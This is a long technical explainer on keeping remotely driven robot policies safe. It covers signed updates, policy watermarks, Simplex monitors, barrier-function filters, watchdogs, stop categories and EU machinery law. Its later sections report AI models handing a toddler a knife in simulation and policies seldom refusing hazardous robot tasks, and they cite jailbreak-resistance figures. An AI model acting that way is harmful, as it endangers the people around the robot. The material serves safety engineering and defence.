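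A robot with a Linux computer needs little computation to check signatures, because the server creates them and the robot checks one per chunk instead of one per movement. The satellite prototype was a harder test than most robots would face. Its two computers sent each other ten signed commands a second while each also ran a control task 100 times a second and compressed images. They accepted all 3,575 commands, and the control task never missed a deadline. When one computer had an outdated key for the other, it rejected all 1,219 commands it received.

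Checking signatures is slow on very small processors. In *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+*, Chhetri, Dhakal and Gautam (2026) tested a $4 Raspberry Pi Pico, which has the kind of chip a maker might put in a simple motor controller. It took 44 milliseconds to check an ML-DSA-44 signature and an average of 159 milliseconds to create one. Creation time varies because the algorithm sometimes has to start again, and the slowest of 10,000 signatures took 1.16 seconds. Such a chip couldn't check every movement at 50 Hz, which leaves only 20 milliseconds for each. Checking one chunk of movements every half second would take about 9% of its time, but would delay each chunk by more than two control steps. Optimised code would be faster than the portable version they tested.

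Authenticating messages with a shared secret takes less computation. When a robot and a server set up a TLS connection, they agree on a key that lets each add a short authentication tag to every message, which takes microseconds. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) measured the delay this kind of protection adds in DDS, the messaging software under most ROS 2 systems. The delay was most noticeable for small messages, because each message has a fixed overhead. Sending one chunk of 50 movements should therefore add less delay than sending 50 separate messages.

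Tags are enough if the robot connects directly to the attested program. Signatures are worth the extra time when a gateway relays the messages, since TLS protects only one connection at a time. They are also better evidence after an accident, because the robot holds the same secret as the server and could have created any tag in its own log, but it can't create the server's signature.

### Recognising a policy from its motion

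A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets someone with a secret key recognise a policy from its behaviour. Developers mainly want watermarks to catch companies that resell stolen policies. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) also proposes using them to investigate accidents when the robot's own logs are missing or false.

CoNoCo, a method from the University of Cambridge, works with policies that add a little randomness to each action. It replaces the ordinary random noise with noise generated from a secret key and concentrated in a secret band of frequencies. At any single moment, the noise has the same distribution as before. The pattern can be detected only over time, by someone who can regenerate it.

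To look for the watermark, an investigator regenerates the noise, X, and compares it with the motion in a recording, Y. At each frequency f, they calculate the coherency:

C(f) = S_XY(f) / √(S_XX(f) · S_YY(f))

S_XX and S_YY are the power of the two signals at that frequency, and S_XY measures how strongly the signals vary together. The size of C ranges from 0, for unrelated signals, to 1. A robot's weight and gearing change the strength and timing of the vibrations, but the size of C stays the same if these effects are steady and linear. This makes it possible to add the pattern to motor commands and detect it in video.

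Other motion lowers |C|. If the watermark has r times the power of everything else at a frequency, then |C|² = r/(r + 1). |C| is 0.71 when the two powers are equal and 0.30 when the watermark has a tenth of the power of everything else.

The Cambridge group tested CoNoCo on a small wheeled robot driving to random points while motion-capture cameras recorded it. With 50 seconds of data per recording, the method reliably distinguished watermarked recordings from unwatermarked ones. The robot's path looked normal, and checking with the wrong key detected no watermark. In simulation, the method also worked well with ordinary video. But the cameras always had a clear view, which they wouldn't have in a crowded warehouse.

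Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, put the pattern earlier in the process. A model such as π0.5 starts each chunk from random numbers, z, and they mix in numbers r generated from a key:

z′ = √(1 − β²) · z + β · r

If β is 0.6, the mixture is 0.8z + 0.6r. Its variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, the same as for ordinary random numbers, so nobody without the key can tell a single draw from an ordinary one. The tests used the strongest setting, β = 1, in up to five chunks per run. To check a suspect robot, the owner records its actions, searches for starting numbers that would have produced them, and compares those numbers with the key's.

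In simulations of two models on two sets of tasks, the method detected the watermark every time in all four combinations of model and task set, using 16 runs per decision. The false-alarm rate was set to 1%, but reached 2.4% in one combination. Task success changed by −4 to +7 percentage points. A reseller could still hide the watermark by heavily smoothing or jittering the actions. For π0.5 on one set of tasks, this cut detection below 20% even with 64 runs, and the robot worked almost as well as before.

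The two groups disagree about how easily someone could remove a pattern like CoNoCo's. Liu and colleagues argue that a reseller could find its frequency band and filter it out. In their test, such a filter cut single-run detection from 82% to 17% for π0.5. However, the watermark they filtered was a set of simple waves, which are easier to find than noise. When Amir and colleagues jammed CoNoCo's secret band directly, the jamming either spoiled the robot's performance or barely affected detection. Nobody has yet tested Liu's filter on CoNoCo.

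A third approach, described in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), is to train the model before release to respond to a secret query. This adds a benign backdoor, and a buyer would have reason to ask what else might trigger it.

All of this evidence comes too late to block a command. CoNoCo needed 50 seconds of motion in its test, and sixteen runs of π0.5 take about 4,250 movements, or 85 seconds at 50 movements a second. A robot finishes a single bad chunk in one second. An intruder could also leave the genuine policy running and forge only an occasional chunk, which would hardly affect the watermark. Watermarks are more useful for periodic audits, particularly of a hosted policy whose provider doesn't offer attestation. The customer would need the provider's key or an auditor who has it.

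### A valid signature on a bad policy

If a maker signs a policy that is faulty or has a backdoor, the policy will pass every check described so far. Signing still helps because it identifies who approved the policy and which version each robot was running, so investigators can trace the mistake and the maker can withdraw that version.

The maker can also reduce the chance of a bad approval by giving one of the required keys to a safety tester who doesn't report to the development team. A small company might pay an outside laboratory to hold that key. The remaining protection has to come from limits on the robot itself. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, calls such limits the last line of defence against physical harm.

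Signature checks also give the maker more power over robots it has sold. If a robot accepts only its maker's signature, its owner can't install another policy, even after the maker has gone out of business and nobody signs timestamps any more. TUF partly solves this, because its targets role can delegate limited trust to other keys. A maker could let a factory sign its own policies while keeping sole control of the firmware and safety settings. A household robot could require its owner to press a button inside the casing to add a key, because an intruder on the network couldn't press it.

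### Robots that outlive their cryptography

Chhetri and colleagues put the working life of connected devices in industry and medicine at 10 to 20 years. Most of these devices use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which a large enough quantum computer would break. Anyone with such a computer could calculate a maker's private key from the public key in any of its robots, then use it to sign any policy. The three signature methods defined in The Update Framework's reference software are all vulnerable to this attack, although the specification allows others.

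According to Chhetri and colleagues, NIST requires US federal systems to replace these methods with quantum-resistant standards by 2035. El-Hadedy and Hwu note that the National Security Agency expects new purchases for national security systems to use ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA, from January 2027. The Raspberry Pi Pico took 120 milliseconds to check an ML-DSA-87 signature, nearly three times as long as for the smallest version.

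The replacements could fail too. ML-DSA, which NIST standardized in August 2024, relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). SIKE, an encryption method based on different mathematics, had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process when researchers broke it in 2022 with an ordinary computer.

A robot maker therefore shouldn't rely permanently on any one method. It can require two signatures on every update, one from an older method and one from ML-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both. This adds little work, since a robot checks an update only once.

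Governments have treated signatures as less urgent than encryption. According to *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026), US federal policy sets the deadline for authentication a year after the one for key exchange, and quantum-resistant signing lags well behind encryption in practice. Encryption comes first because an eavesdropper can record encrypted video today and decrypt it years later, whereas a forger can't sign anything until a quantum attack works. This reasoning assumes the maker can replace the keys before then.

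The secure-boot key is the hardest to replace because it is permanent. For a robot sold now, a maker could choose SLH-DSA, a signature standard whose security depends on hash functions instead of lattices. Its signatures are large and slow to create. That would be a serious drawback for action chunks, but it matters little for a boot program that changes a few times a year.

Other keys can change through ordinary updates. While the old signatures are still secure, the maker sends out software that can check the new kind, followed by a new root list signed with both old and new keys. Robots then stop accepting the old keys. A robot that was switched off throughout the change would still accept them. If it came back online after someone had broken the old signature method, it would accept a forged root list, so a technician would have to update it by hand before it connected to a network.

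## Limits and stops that work without the remote policy

A policy can pass every signature check and still drive a robot into somebody. The remaining protection comes from speed limits, keep-out zones and automatic stops on the robot itself, which work whichever policy is sending the actions. They follow the principle that an untrusted controller may drive the robot only while a simple, trusted one can still bring it to safety. The trusted controller only has to brake or hold the robot still, not perform its tasks, so engineers can test it thoroughly.

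### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, in 2001. *S3A* (2012), a security design based on it, sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". Simplex has three parts:

- The complex controller does the robot's normal work. It performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe.
- The safety controller does very little, and engineers have verified it.
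- The monitor decides which of the two drives the machine.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the rule for switching to the safety controller. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the safety controller could take over at that moment and keep the machine within its limits from then on. The monitor has to switch before the machine leaves the recoverable region, which is smaller than the admissible one.

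A wheeled robot moving towards a wall at v = 1 m/s, with brakes that slow it by a = 2 m/s², needs v²/(2a) = 0.25 metres to stop. At 20 centimetres from the wall, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but not recoverable because no controller can prevent the collision. If the monitor checks every 20 milliseconds, the robot can travel another 2 centimetres before the next check, so the monitor should switch at 27 centimetres.

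For machines with more complicated motion, engineers can find the recoverable region with a Lyapunov function. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes how this gives an ellipsoid of safe states. Simplex needs a Lyapunov function only for the small safety controller, so it doesn't matter here that VLAs lack one.

*S3A* notes that Simplex allows safe upgrades of the complex controller because the safety guarantee does not depend on that controller. Simplex therefore suits runtime swaps well. The braking calculation would stay the same however often an operator or an intruder replaced the policy.

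The safety controller can be a single predetermined manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground by rolling them and pulling up. The same paper describes a variant that repeatedly computes a safe escape path while the machine runs. If the latest attempt finds no safe path, the machine follows the last one it found. A robot could apply this to an action chunk by checking before each movement that it could still stop safely afterwards.

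The main drawback is lost performance. On a wet floor, the robot's brakes might manage only 1 m/s², which doubles the stopping distance to half a metre. A designer who always assumes a wet floor makes the robot slow down near every wall, even on dry days. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) presents a method intended to reduce this loss. It computes the recoverable region for current conditions and chooses among several safety controllers, since one may be able to recover where another can't. Both features make the trusted part of the system larger and harder to verify.

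The original design also assumed that only the complex controller would fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* stresses that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the monitor run correctly. An intruder who controls the computer that runs all three can switch off the monitor.

### A filter that changes only the dangerous commands

Simplex takes control away from the policy altogether, whereas a safety filter checks each commanded movement and changes it only as much as needed to keep it within the limit.

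Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), where x is the robot's state. The function is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative beyond it. The filter lets h fall towards zero, but ever more slowly as the edge gets closer:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ sets how late the filter steps in. For the robot approaching a wall at distance d, a suitable function is the distance left after braking, h = d − v²/(2a). If u is the commanded acceleration, the condition becomes:

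−v − vu/a ≥ −γ(d − v²/(2a))

With γ = 5 per second and the robot still moving at 1 m/s, this gives the following limits.

| Distance to the wall | Distance left after braking | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 0.35 m | Speeding up by at most 1.5 m/s² |
| 0.45 m | 0.20 m | No speeding up |
| 0.35 m | 0.10 m | Braking at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 0.25 m | 0 | Full braking at 2 m/s² |

The filter must therefore act before the robot is 0.25 metres from the limit, and here it starts at 0.45 metres. A smaller γ would make it start earlier and brake more gently.

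Arm filters often use a simpler version that assumes the arm can change speed at once. In *ProbeAct* (2026), a system that helps a VLA recover from failed attempts, the barrier is a sphere of radius r around a point c:

h(x) = ‖x − c‖² − r²

The commanded velocity u must satisfy ∇h(x)ᵀu ≥ −γh(x), where ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, here straight away from the centre. If the sphere has a radius of 10 centimetres, the gripper is 15 centimetres from its centre, and γ is 2 per second, then h is 0.0125 and the length of ∇h is 0.3. The gripper can therefore approach the centre at no more than 2 × 0.0125/0.3 = 0.083 m/s. If the policy commands 0.2 m/s straight towards the centre, the filter reduces the speed to 0.083 m/s. It doesn't change sideways motion, so the arm can still slide past the sphere.

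When several limits apply at once, the filter looks for the safe command closest to the policy's command. This search is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that a small computer can solve many times a second.

### What filters cost a VLA

AEGIS, described in *VLSA* (2025), puts a filter of this kind after the policy and leaves the network unchanged. The filter needs little computation because it uses a single linear constraint. *VLSA* reports that AEGIS improved both safety and task success, and took the fewest steps, in simulation on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. These results are plausible because an arm that gets stuck on an obstacle usually also fails its task.

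A run counts as a completed task even if the robot hits an obstacle before putting a bowl on a plate. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore also counts the runs that finish the task without a collision. It adds waypoints to an AEGIS-style filter so that the arm goes around the obstacle and then rejoins its original path.

Another method steers the VLA while it is generating a chunk. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) spreads small corrections over the arm's whole approach instead of turning it sharply near the obstacle. On one bowl-placing task, it completed 100% of runs, compared with 80% for AEGIS. On a harder task, where the arm had to reach between a ramekin and a plate, it completed 70%, fewer than AEGIS. It was also slower than the other methods in three of the four task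 groups, mostly because the policy hesitated when its images contained little useful information.

For remote control, where the two approaches can run matters more than these scores. A filter placed after the policy can run on the robot and doesn't need the model's weights. Steering during generation has to happen wherever the model runs, so a robot with a hosted policy would depend on its provider for this protection, and swapping the policy could remove it. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that also depends on the policy, because it tracks obstacles using the VLA's own attention, the internal weighting of parts of an image. This avoids training a separate detector, but a tampered policy could corrupt the filter's tracking.

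Learned filters can handle hazards that are hard to express as a distance, such as spilling. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested this with a robot handling an open bag. Without a filter, the robot always lifted the bag and spilled its contents. In a comparison of three filters on a learned policy, all three prevented spilling, but two often did so by making the robot stall. One of those two resembled Simplex because it took over from the policy only at the last moment. The third filter, which corrected the motion smoothly, reduced failures and raised task success from two of the three starting positions. From the remaining position, none of the filters lowered the policy's task success.

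Every filter also depends on knowing where things are. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared filters over 50 scenes per task. Filters given the true positions of obstacles consistently completed more tasks than filters that worked from images, with no more collisions. *VLA-Stem* (2026) is a small learned controller that adjusts a VLA's path. It improved collision-free success around still and moving obstacles, both in simulation and on a real robot, without hurting performance when there were no obstacles. But it relied on simplified descriptions of the obstacles and still needs robust vision. It also doesn't yet cover contact or force.

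A filter that monitors only the gripper can let the robot's elbow hit someone. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) addresses this problem. Contact is harder to handle, because a robot has to touch things to be useful. *ProbeAct* switches its filter off while the arm grasps and carries an object. That is reasonable for a filter meant to prevent repeated mistakes, but a filter meant to protect people would then be off while the arm carried something dangerous, such as a hot pan. *ProbeAct* also does not create a permanent zone after every small error, because too many zones reduce the robot's success rate.

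A robot working near people should therefore have two layers of protection. A VLA filter can prevent most collisions while letting the robot keep working. Beneath it, a much cruder limit on speed and force should work without a camera and apply at all times, including during a grasp.

### When messages stop

A watchdog is a timer that another program has to keep resetting. If the resets stop, the watchdog triggers a safe action. On a robot with a remote policy, it guards against a broken connection, a crashed server and a frozen local program.

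A short timeout limits how far the robot can travel but causes needless stops. After the last message arrives, the wheeled robot travels v × T + v²/(2a), where T is the timeout. That is 0.35 metres for a timeout of 0.1 seconds and 0.75 metres for 0.5 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues cite network delays of hundreds of milliseconds when a robot moves between transmitters, so the shorter timeout could stop a warehouse robot several times on each trip. A sensible compromise is to slow the robot after the first missed messages and stop it only if messages still don't arrive.

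The watchdog timer should measure the age of the camera image used to compute the current movement. A watchdog that only counted messages would not detect a faulty server that kept sending chunks computed from an old image. Similarly, the resets that show the robot's main program is working should come from the control loop itself, because a separate background task can keep sending them after the control loop has frozen.

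Some machines can't simply stop when commands stop arriving. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies Simplex to a drone. When an attack or fault pushes the drone outside its safety envelope, the monitor switches to a simple controller that keeps it stable in the air.

### Three ways to stop

Machine designers divide stops into three categories, set out in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

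| Category | What happens | Typical drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine cuts power to its motors at once, and any brakes engage | A fast arm may swing off its path, and a legged robot falls |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest, then lose power | The controller has to work until the machine is still |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest and keep their power | A later fault could start the machine moving again |

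Cutting power is the most reliable way to stop the robot because it needs no software. A category 2 stop is the most convenient because the robot can hold its load and resume quickly, but the safety controller must then continuously check that the robot is standing still.

A person who sees danger triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for it, and somebody must reset the button by hand before the machine can restart. A protective stop triggers automatically, for example when a scanner detects someone entering the work area or a joint exceeds its speed limit. Depending on the design, the robot can resume once the area is clear.

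Designers must decide separately what the gripper does when the power fails. If it opens, the robot may drop a heavy part on someone's foot, but if it stays closed, it may keep hold of a trapped finger. Designers usually let the gripper keep its hold and provide a way to open it by hand.

### How far away a person has to be

A protective stop helps only if it begins early enough. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, gives a formula for the distance at which the robot has to start stopping:

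S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- T_r is the time from detecting the person to the start of braking, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop.
- S_s is the distance the robot travels while stopping.
- C, Z_d and Z_r are allowances for how far someone can reach before the sensor notices, and for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

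Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, and the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The robot travels 0.10 metres in the 0.1 seconds it takes to react, then 0.15 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres in that time. The total is 0.89 metres before the allowances.

If the robot sends its camera images to a server to detect people, the delay counts as reaction time.

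| Where detection runs | Reaction time | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Distance before allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot | 0.1 s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.89 m |
| On a server, 0.2 s of delay | 0.3 s | 0.96 m | 0.45 m | 1.41 m |
| On a server, 1 s of delay | 1.1 s | 2.24 m | 1.25 m | 3.49 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres to the clear space required, because both the person and the robot keep moving. The designer has to use the longest delay that could occur, since the delay could be above average when somebody walks in. A network that sometimes pauses for a second would require 3.5 metres of clear space, more than most kitchens have. If the connection fails altogether, no distance is enough unless a local watchdog stops the robot.

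Slowing down works much better than adding space. At 0.25 m/s, with the same brakes and local detection, the robot needs only 0.31 metres of space. Many robots therefore slow down in steps as a person approaches and stop only when the person is close.

The formula is for robots that must stop before contact. A robot that works within arm's reach of people can instead limit how hard it hits them. Feng and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 also lists the force, pressure and energy that the human body can tolerate. Those limits allow a gentle bump from a rounded arm, and a controller on the robot can enforce them without a camera by measuring the load on each joint.

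### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power makes most factory arms safe, because their brakes hold the joints. A humanoid collapses without power, and a large one could seriously injure a child or someone in a wheelchair if it fell on them.

Even with power, a walking robot can't stop just anywhere. A common simplified model treats it as a weight balanced on a massless leg. To come to rest, it has to put a foot v√(z/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its speed, z is the height of its centre of mass, and g is gravity. At 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, that is 30 centimetres. If a child or a box is on that spot, the robot can't make that stop, so its recoverable region depends on where it can put its feet.

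A humanoid needs at least two kinds of stop. In most cases, it should take a last step, stand or kneel, and then cut power, as in a category 1 stop. A button on its body can cut the power at once, for example when the robot is crushing someone and the resulting fall would do less harm.

This makes the trusted part much more complicated. A program that keeps a humanoid upright needs good sensors and fast motor control, and many humanoids use a trained neural network for balance. The recovery policy tested in *Continue, Abort, or Fall* failed in two of 19 trials. That is impressive for acrobatics, but the Simplex standard requires the safety controller to recover from every state in its region. Until balance controllers are far more reliable, people should stay at least the robot's height away from a standing humanoid, or the robot should sit or kneel when people come close. Robots with wheels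 or a wide base avoid most of this problem.

The balance controller also has to be local. If it comes with the remote policy, swapping the policy can also replace the robot's way of stopping.

### When an intruder uses the stop

Every automatic stop gives an intruder a way to disable the robot. Blocking the network triggers the watchdog, and false sensor readings can trigger a protective stop. If a worker needs five minutes to inspect and restart each robot, recovering from one false stop sent to 60 robots takes five hours of labour.

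False stops are acceptable for an arm at a workbench, because lost time is less serious than an injury, but they are less acceptable for a robot that delivers medicine or lifts a patient. Frequent false stops also tempt staff to bypass the protection, which leaves people less safe than a slightly less sensitive system would.

An intruder could hurt someone by triggering a legged robot's emergency stop. If a humanoid accepted the stop command without a login, as the Vision 60 did, and the command cut its motors, the intruder could choose when the robot fell. A stop command sent over a network should therefore make a legged robot kneel or sit, and only a button on the robot should cut power immediately.

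Designers can also reduce the problems a stop causes. A protective stop caused by a lost connection can end automatically once fresh, authenticated messages arrive again. A small onboard policy could drive the robot slowly to a parking place so that it doesn't block a fire exit. Staff need a way to release the brakes and push the robot aside.

Local stop buttons should not require a password. A password would add little protection, because an intruder who can press the button is already standing next to the robot, and a bystander could lose a hand while someone logs in.

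### Knives and hot pans

A speed limit is the same whether a robot is holding a sponge or a knife. A push of 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-litre bottle of water, puts 5 newtons on each square centimetre of a 10-square-centimetre pad. The same push through a one-square-millimetre knife tip produces a pressure of 5,000 newtons per square centimetre. A force limit that makes the bare arm safe therefore doesn't make the knife safe. A hot pan can burn someone even with a light touch.

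Ordinary limits also don't depend on who is nearby. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood what was around them when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate doesn't predict what would happen in a home. But a robot could deliver the knife slowly, gently and without touching anything on the way, and a motion limit wouldn't stop it.

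*AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark from the group Robocurve. Three policies, two of them run by the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, controlled pairs of real robot arms and received five deliberately hazardous tasks. In 300 trials, the policies explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were divided evenly among the 15 combinations of model and task, that model refused that task every time. A policy that doesn't refuse may still fail to complete the task, so the count measures willingness rather than injuries.

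Researchers are trying to build some of this meaning into safety filters. *Your Model Already Knows* cites earlier work by Brunke and colleagues that turns common-sense rules into barrier functions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* trains one filter that takes its rule as text, so one network can enforce many constraints. These filters could prevent accidents that a distance limit can't, but they have to recognise the knife first, and nobody can verify them as fully as a speed limit. They should be added on top of the simple limits rather than replace them.

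Owners can avoid part of the problem even if the robot can't recognize what it is holding. They can keep knives in a locked drawer, or fit the robot with a blunt gripper that can't hold a thin handle. A commercial kitchen could put its cutting robot behind a guard. The robot can also treat everything it holds as dangerous and stop farther from people whenever its gripper is closed. This would slow it down even when it carries a sponge, but it requires only a switch in the gripper.

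### What NVIDIA and Google DeepMind offer

SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (2026) describes safety products that NVIDIA announced in June. Halos for Robotics includes the IGX Thor industrial computer and a component that connects sensors to it. Its software, Halos OS, supports safety functions on the robot. Optional applications add the view from external cameras and use AI agents to adjust the robot's behaviour. NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory that helps companies prepare for certification by outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses and factories, was the first user.

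Outside certification is the most valuable part, because an independent examiner has a reason to look for faults that the maker missed. External cameras can detect a person hidden from the robot by a corner, but if the robot relies on them to stop, the separation distance must allow for their network delay. A buyer should ask whether the safety functions would keep working if an intruder controlled the software that runs the policy, particularly when both use the same computer.

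Google DeepMind's safety features lie mostly in the models. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced a new VLA on 10 November, describing it as improving "dexterity, reliability, and safety". The clearest safety figure the company published that day was for a different model, the general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon, which it said had 99.5% resistance to jailbreaks, instructions worded to get round a model's safety rules (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026). The earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks, scored 82%. Google DeepMind also released a public jailbreak test for robots, but didn't say that the 99.5% came from it.

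The improvement from 82% to 99.5% cuts successful jailbreaks from 36 in 200 attempts to one in 200. But an attacker can keep trying, and if attempts were independent, 200 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A model's resistance to bad instructions also gives no protection once somebody has replaced that model.

Google's models can also trigger stops. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, show the model halting a humanoid and letting it resume once the area is clear. Developers can use the model through Google's online service, but the network delay and the model's processing time would then add to the robot's reaction time. The ASIMOV-Agentic test separately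 measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is unsure.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes these measures as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice should cover. The company said that stopping for people in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and left safe use of the equipment to its customers. It was right to treat the feature this way. A model that detects a child reaching for a cable can prevent accidents that no scanner would detect, but the scanner keeps working when the model is wrong, slow or missing.

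### What makes the local layer independent

A limit on the robot is independent only if whoever controls the policy can't change the limit. A speed cap in the same program as the policy client isn't independent, even though it runs locally.

The strongest protection is to run the safety checks on separate hardware. *S3A* puts the safety controller and monitor on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one task, while the complex controller runs on an ordinary processor. Malware on the processor can still send bad commands, but it can't rewrite the circuit that checks them. In many robots, a certified safety controller with two processors could check the commands instead, stopping the machine whenever the processors disagree.

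The safety controller also needs its own sensor readings. If it got its joint speeds from the main computer, false readings like those in the experiment by Shen and colleagues could hide an arm moving at twice the limit. It should read the joint sensors directly, preferably two on each joint. It should have its own wiring to the circuit that cuts motor power, because an intruder in the main computer can block a stop signal that has to pass through it.

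Nobody should be able to reprogram this controller over a network. A physical key switch can prevent this by disconnecting the programming circuit unless someone at the robot turns the key, but it only works while the key is in the locked position. In the TRITON attack, intruders reached a safety controller whose key was set to allow programming. Household robots could use a button inside the casing instead of a key.

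If the safety controller can't be updated remotely, fixing a flaw in it requires a visit or a recall. This is a good reason to keep its program short, with only speed, force, position and timing limits, and to leave tasks such as recognising knives to another computer. A maker could still send some changes remotely if the hardware accepted only stricter limits. For example, it could lower a speed cap from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s after an accident, but raising it again would require someone at the robot. An intruder could abuse this to slow a fleet almost to a stop, but not to make it faster.

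Shared parts can make the two computers less independent. A single fault in a shared power supply can disable both, so the motor brakes should engage by themselves when power fails. If both computers rely on one camera, a sticker over the lens blocks the view for both.

An owner can check much of this with the robot in an empty, fenced area. The robot should stop within the stated distance if the owner unplugs the network or shuts down the main computer mid-movement. If a test policy commands a speed above the cap, the robot should still move at or below the cap. The measured limits should be exactly the same when the owner repeats the test with a different policy.

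## What laws and standards require

The EU's current machine-safety law dates from 2006 and doesn't mention deliberate attacks. On 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, will replace it and require makers to protect machines against tampering. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law for products with software, already requires makers to report some attacks.

In July 2026 the European Union changed several AI deadlines through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but most of the dates that matter for robots stayed the same.

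| Duty | Applies from | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Report exploited flaws and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 September 2026 | None |
| Protect machines against tampering (Machinery Regulation) | 20 January 2027 | None |
| Secure design and secure updates (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 December 2027 | None |
| AI-specific requirements for machines | By 2 August 2028 | A year later than planned, and under the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act |

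The Machinery Regulation excludes military and police machines, research machines for temporary laboratory use, and most household appliances. It therefore doesn't cover robot vacuums, although the Cyber Resilience Act covers their software. It is unclear whether a home humanoid counts as a household appliance.

### Must makers protect control software from tampering?

The Machinery Regulation covers software as far as it matters for safety. It also requires that connecting a machine to another device, including a remote one, not lead to a hazardous situation. A policy server is a remote device, so it would be hard to justify selling a robot that accepts movement commands without authentication, as LeRobot's client did.

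The maker must also identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The robot must be able to show which installed software it needs to operate safely. It must also keep evidence of changes to its software or configuration, including authorised ones.

These duties suit a policy stored on the robot better than one hosted on a server. A hosted policy isn't installed on the machine, so on a literal reading its provider could replace it without the robot recording anything. An inspector might treat the server's address and the model's name as part of the robot's configuration. The duties would then apply when an engineer edits the address, but not when a provider puts a new network behind the same address and name.

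If a robot has independent speed and force limits, most of its critical software is in the safety controller; otherwise, the policy network and its normalisation settings are critical too. This is an interpretation, though it follows closely from the wording, and it gives makers a legal reason to build an independent safety layer.

Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could cause a hazard. The European Union's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, limit this requirement to proportionate measures that protect safety, so the theft of home maps is a matter for other laws. A maker can hardly claim that an attack was unforeseeable after researchers have published it, as they did with an attack on Unitree's setup channel.

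The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard. The robot must log interventions and each version of its safety software for five years after that version is uploaded.

A lost network connection must not create a hazard, prevent the robot from stopping, or make it drop what it is holding. An arm can meet this requirement with a local watchdog and a gripper that keeps its hold. A humanoid that collapses when it loses its connection would probably violate it.

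Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within their defined task and movement space. It is unclear whether the term covers a network whose weights no longer change after training. A general-purpose VLA that accepts any written instruction also has no obvious defined task.

Nobody outside the company has to check any of this before an ordinary robot is sold. Most robots aren't on the Regulation's list of products that need stricter assessment, so the maker can assess its own design and apply the CE mark, which declares that the product meets EU rules. If a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, an outside body must examine that system, but not the rest of the robot. This could apply to a learned detector that stops the robot near people, but would not apply to a VLA that only folds laundry.

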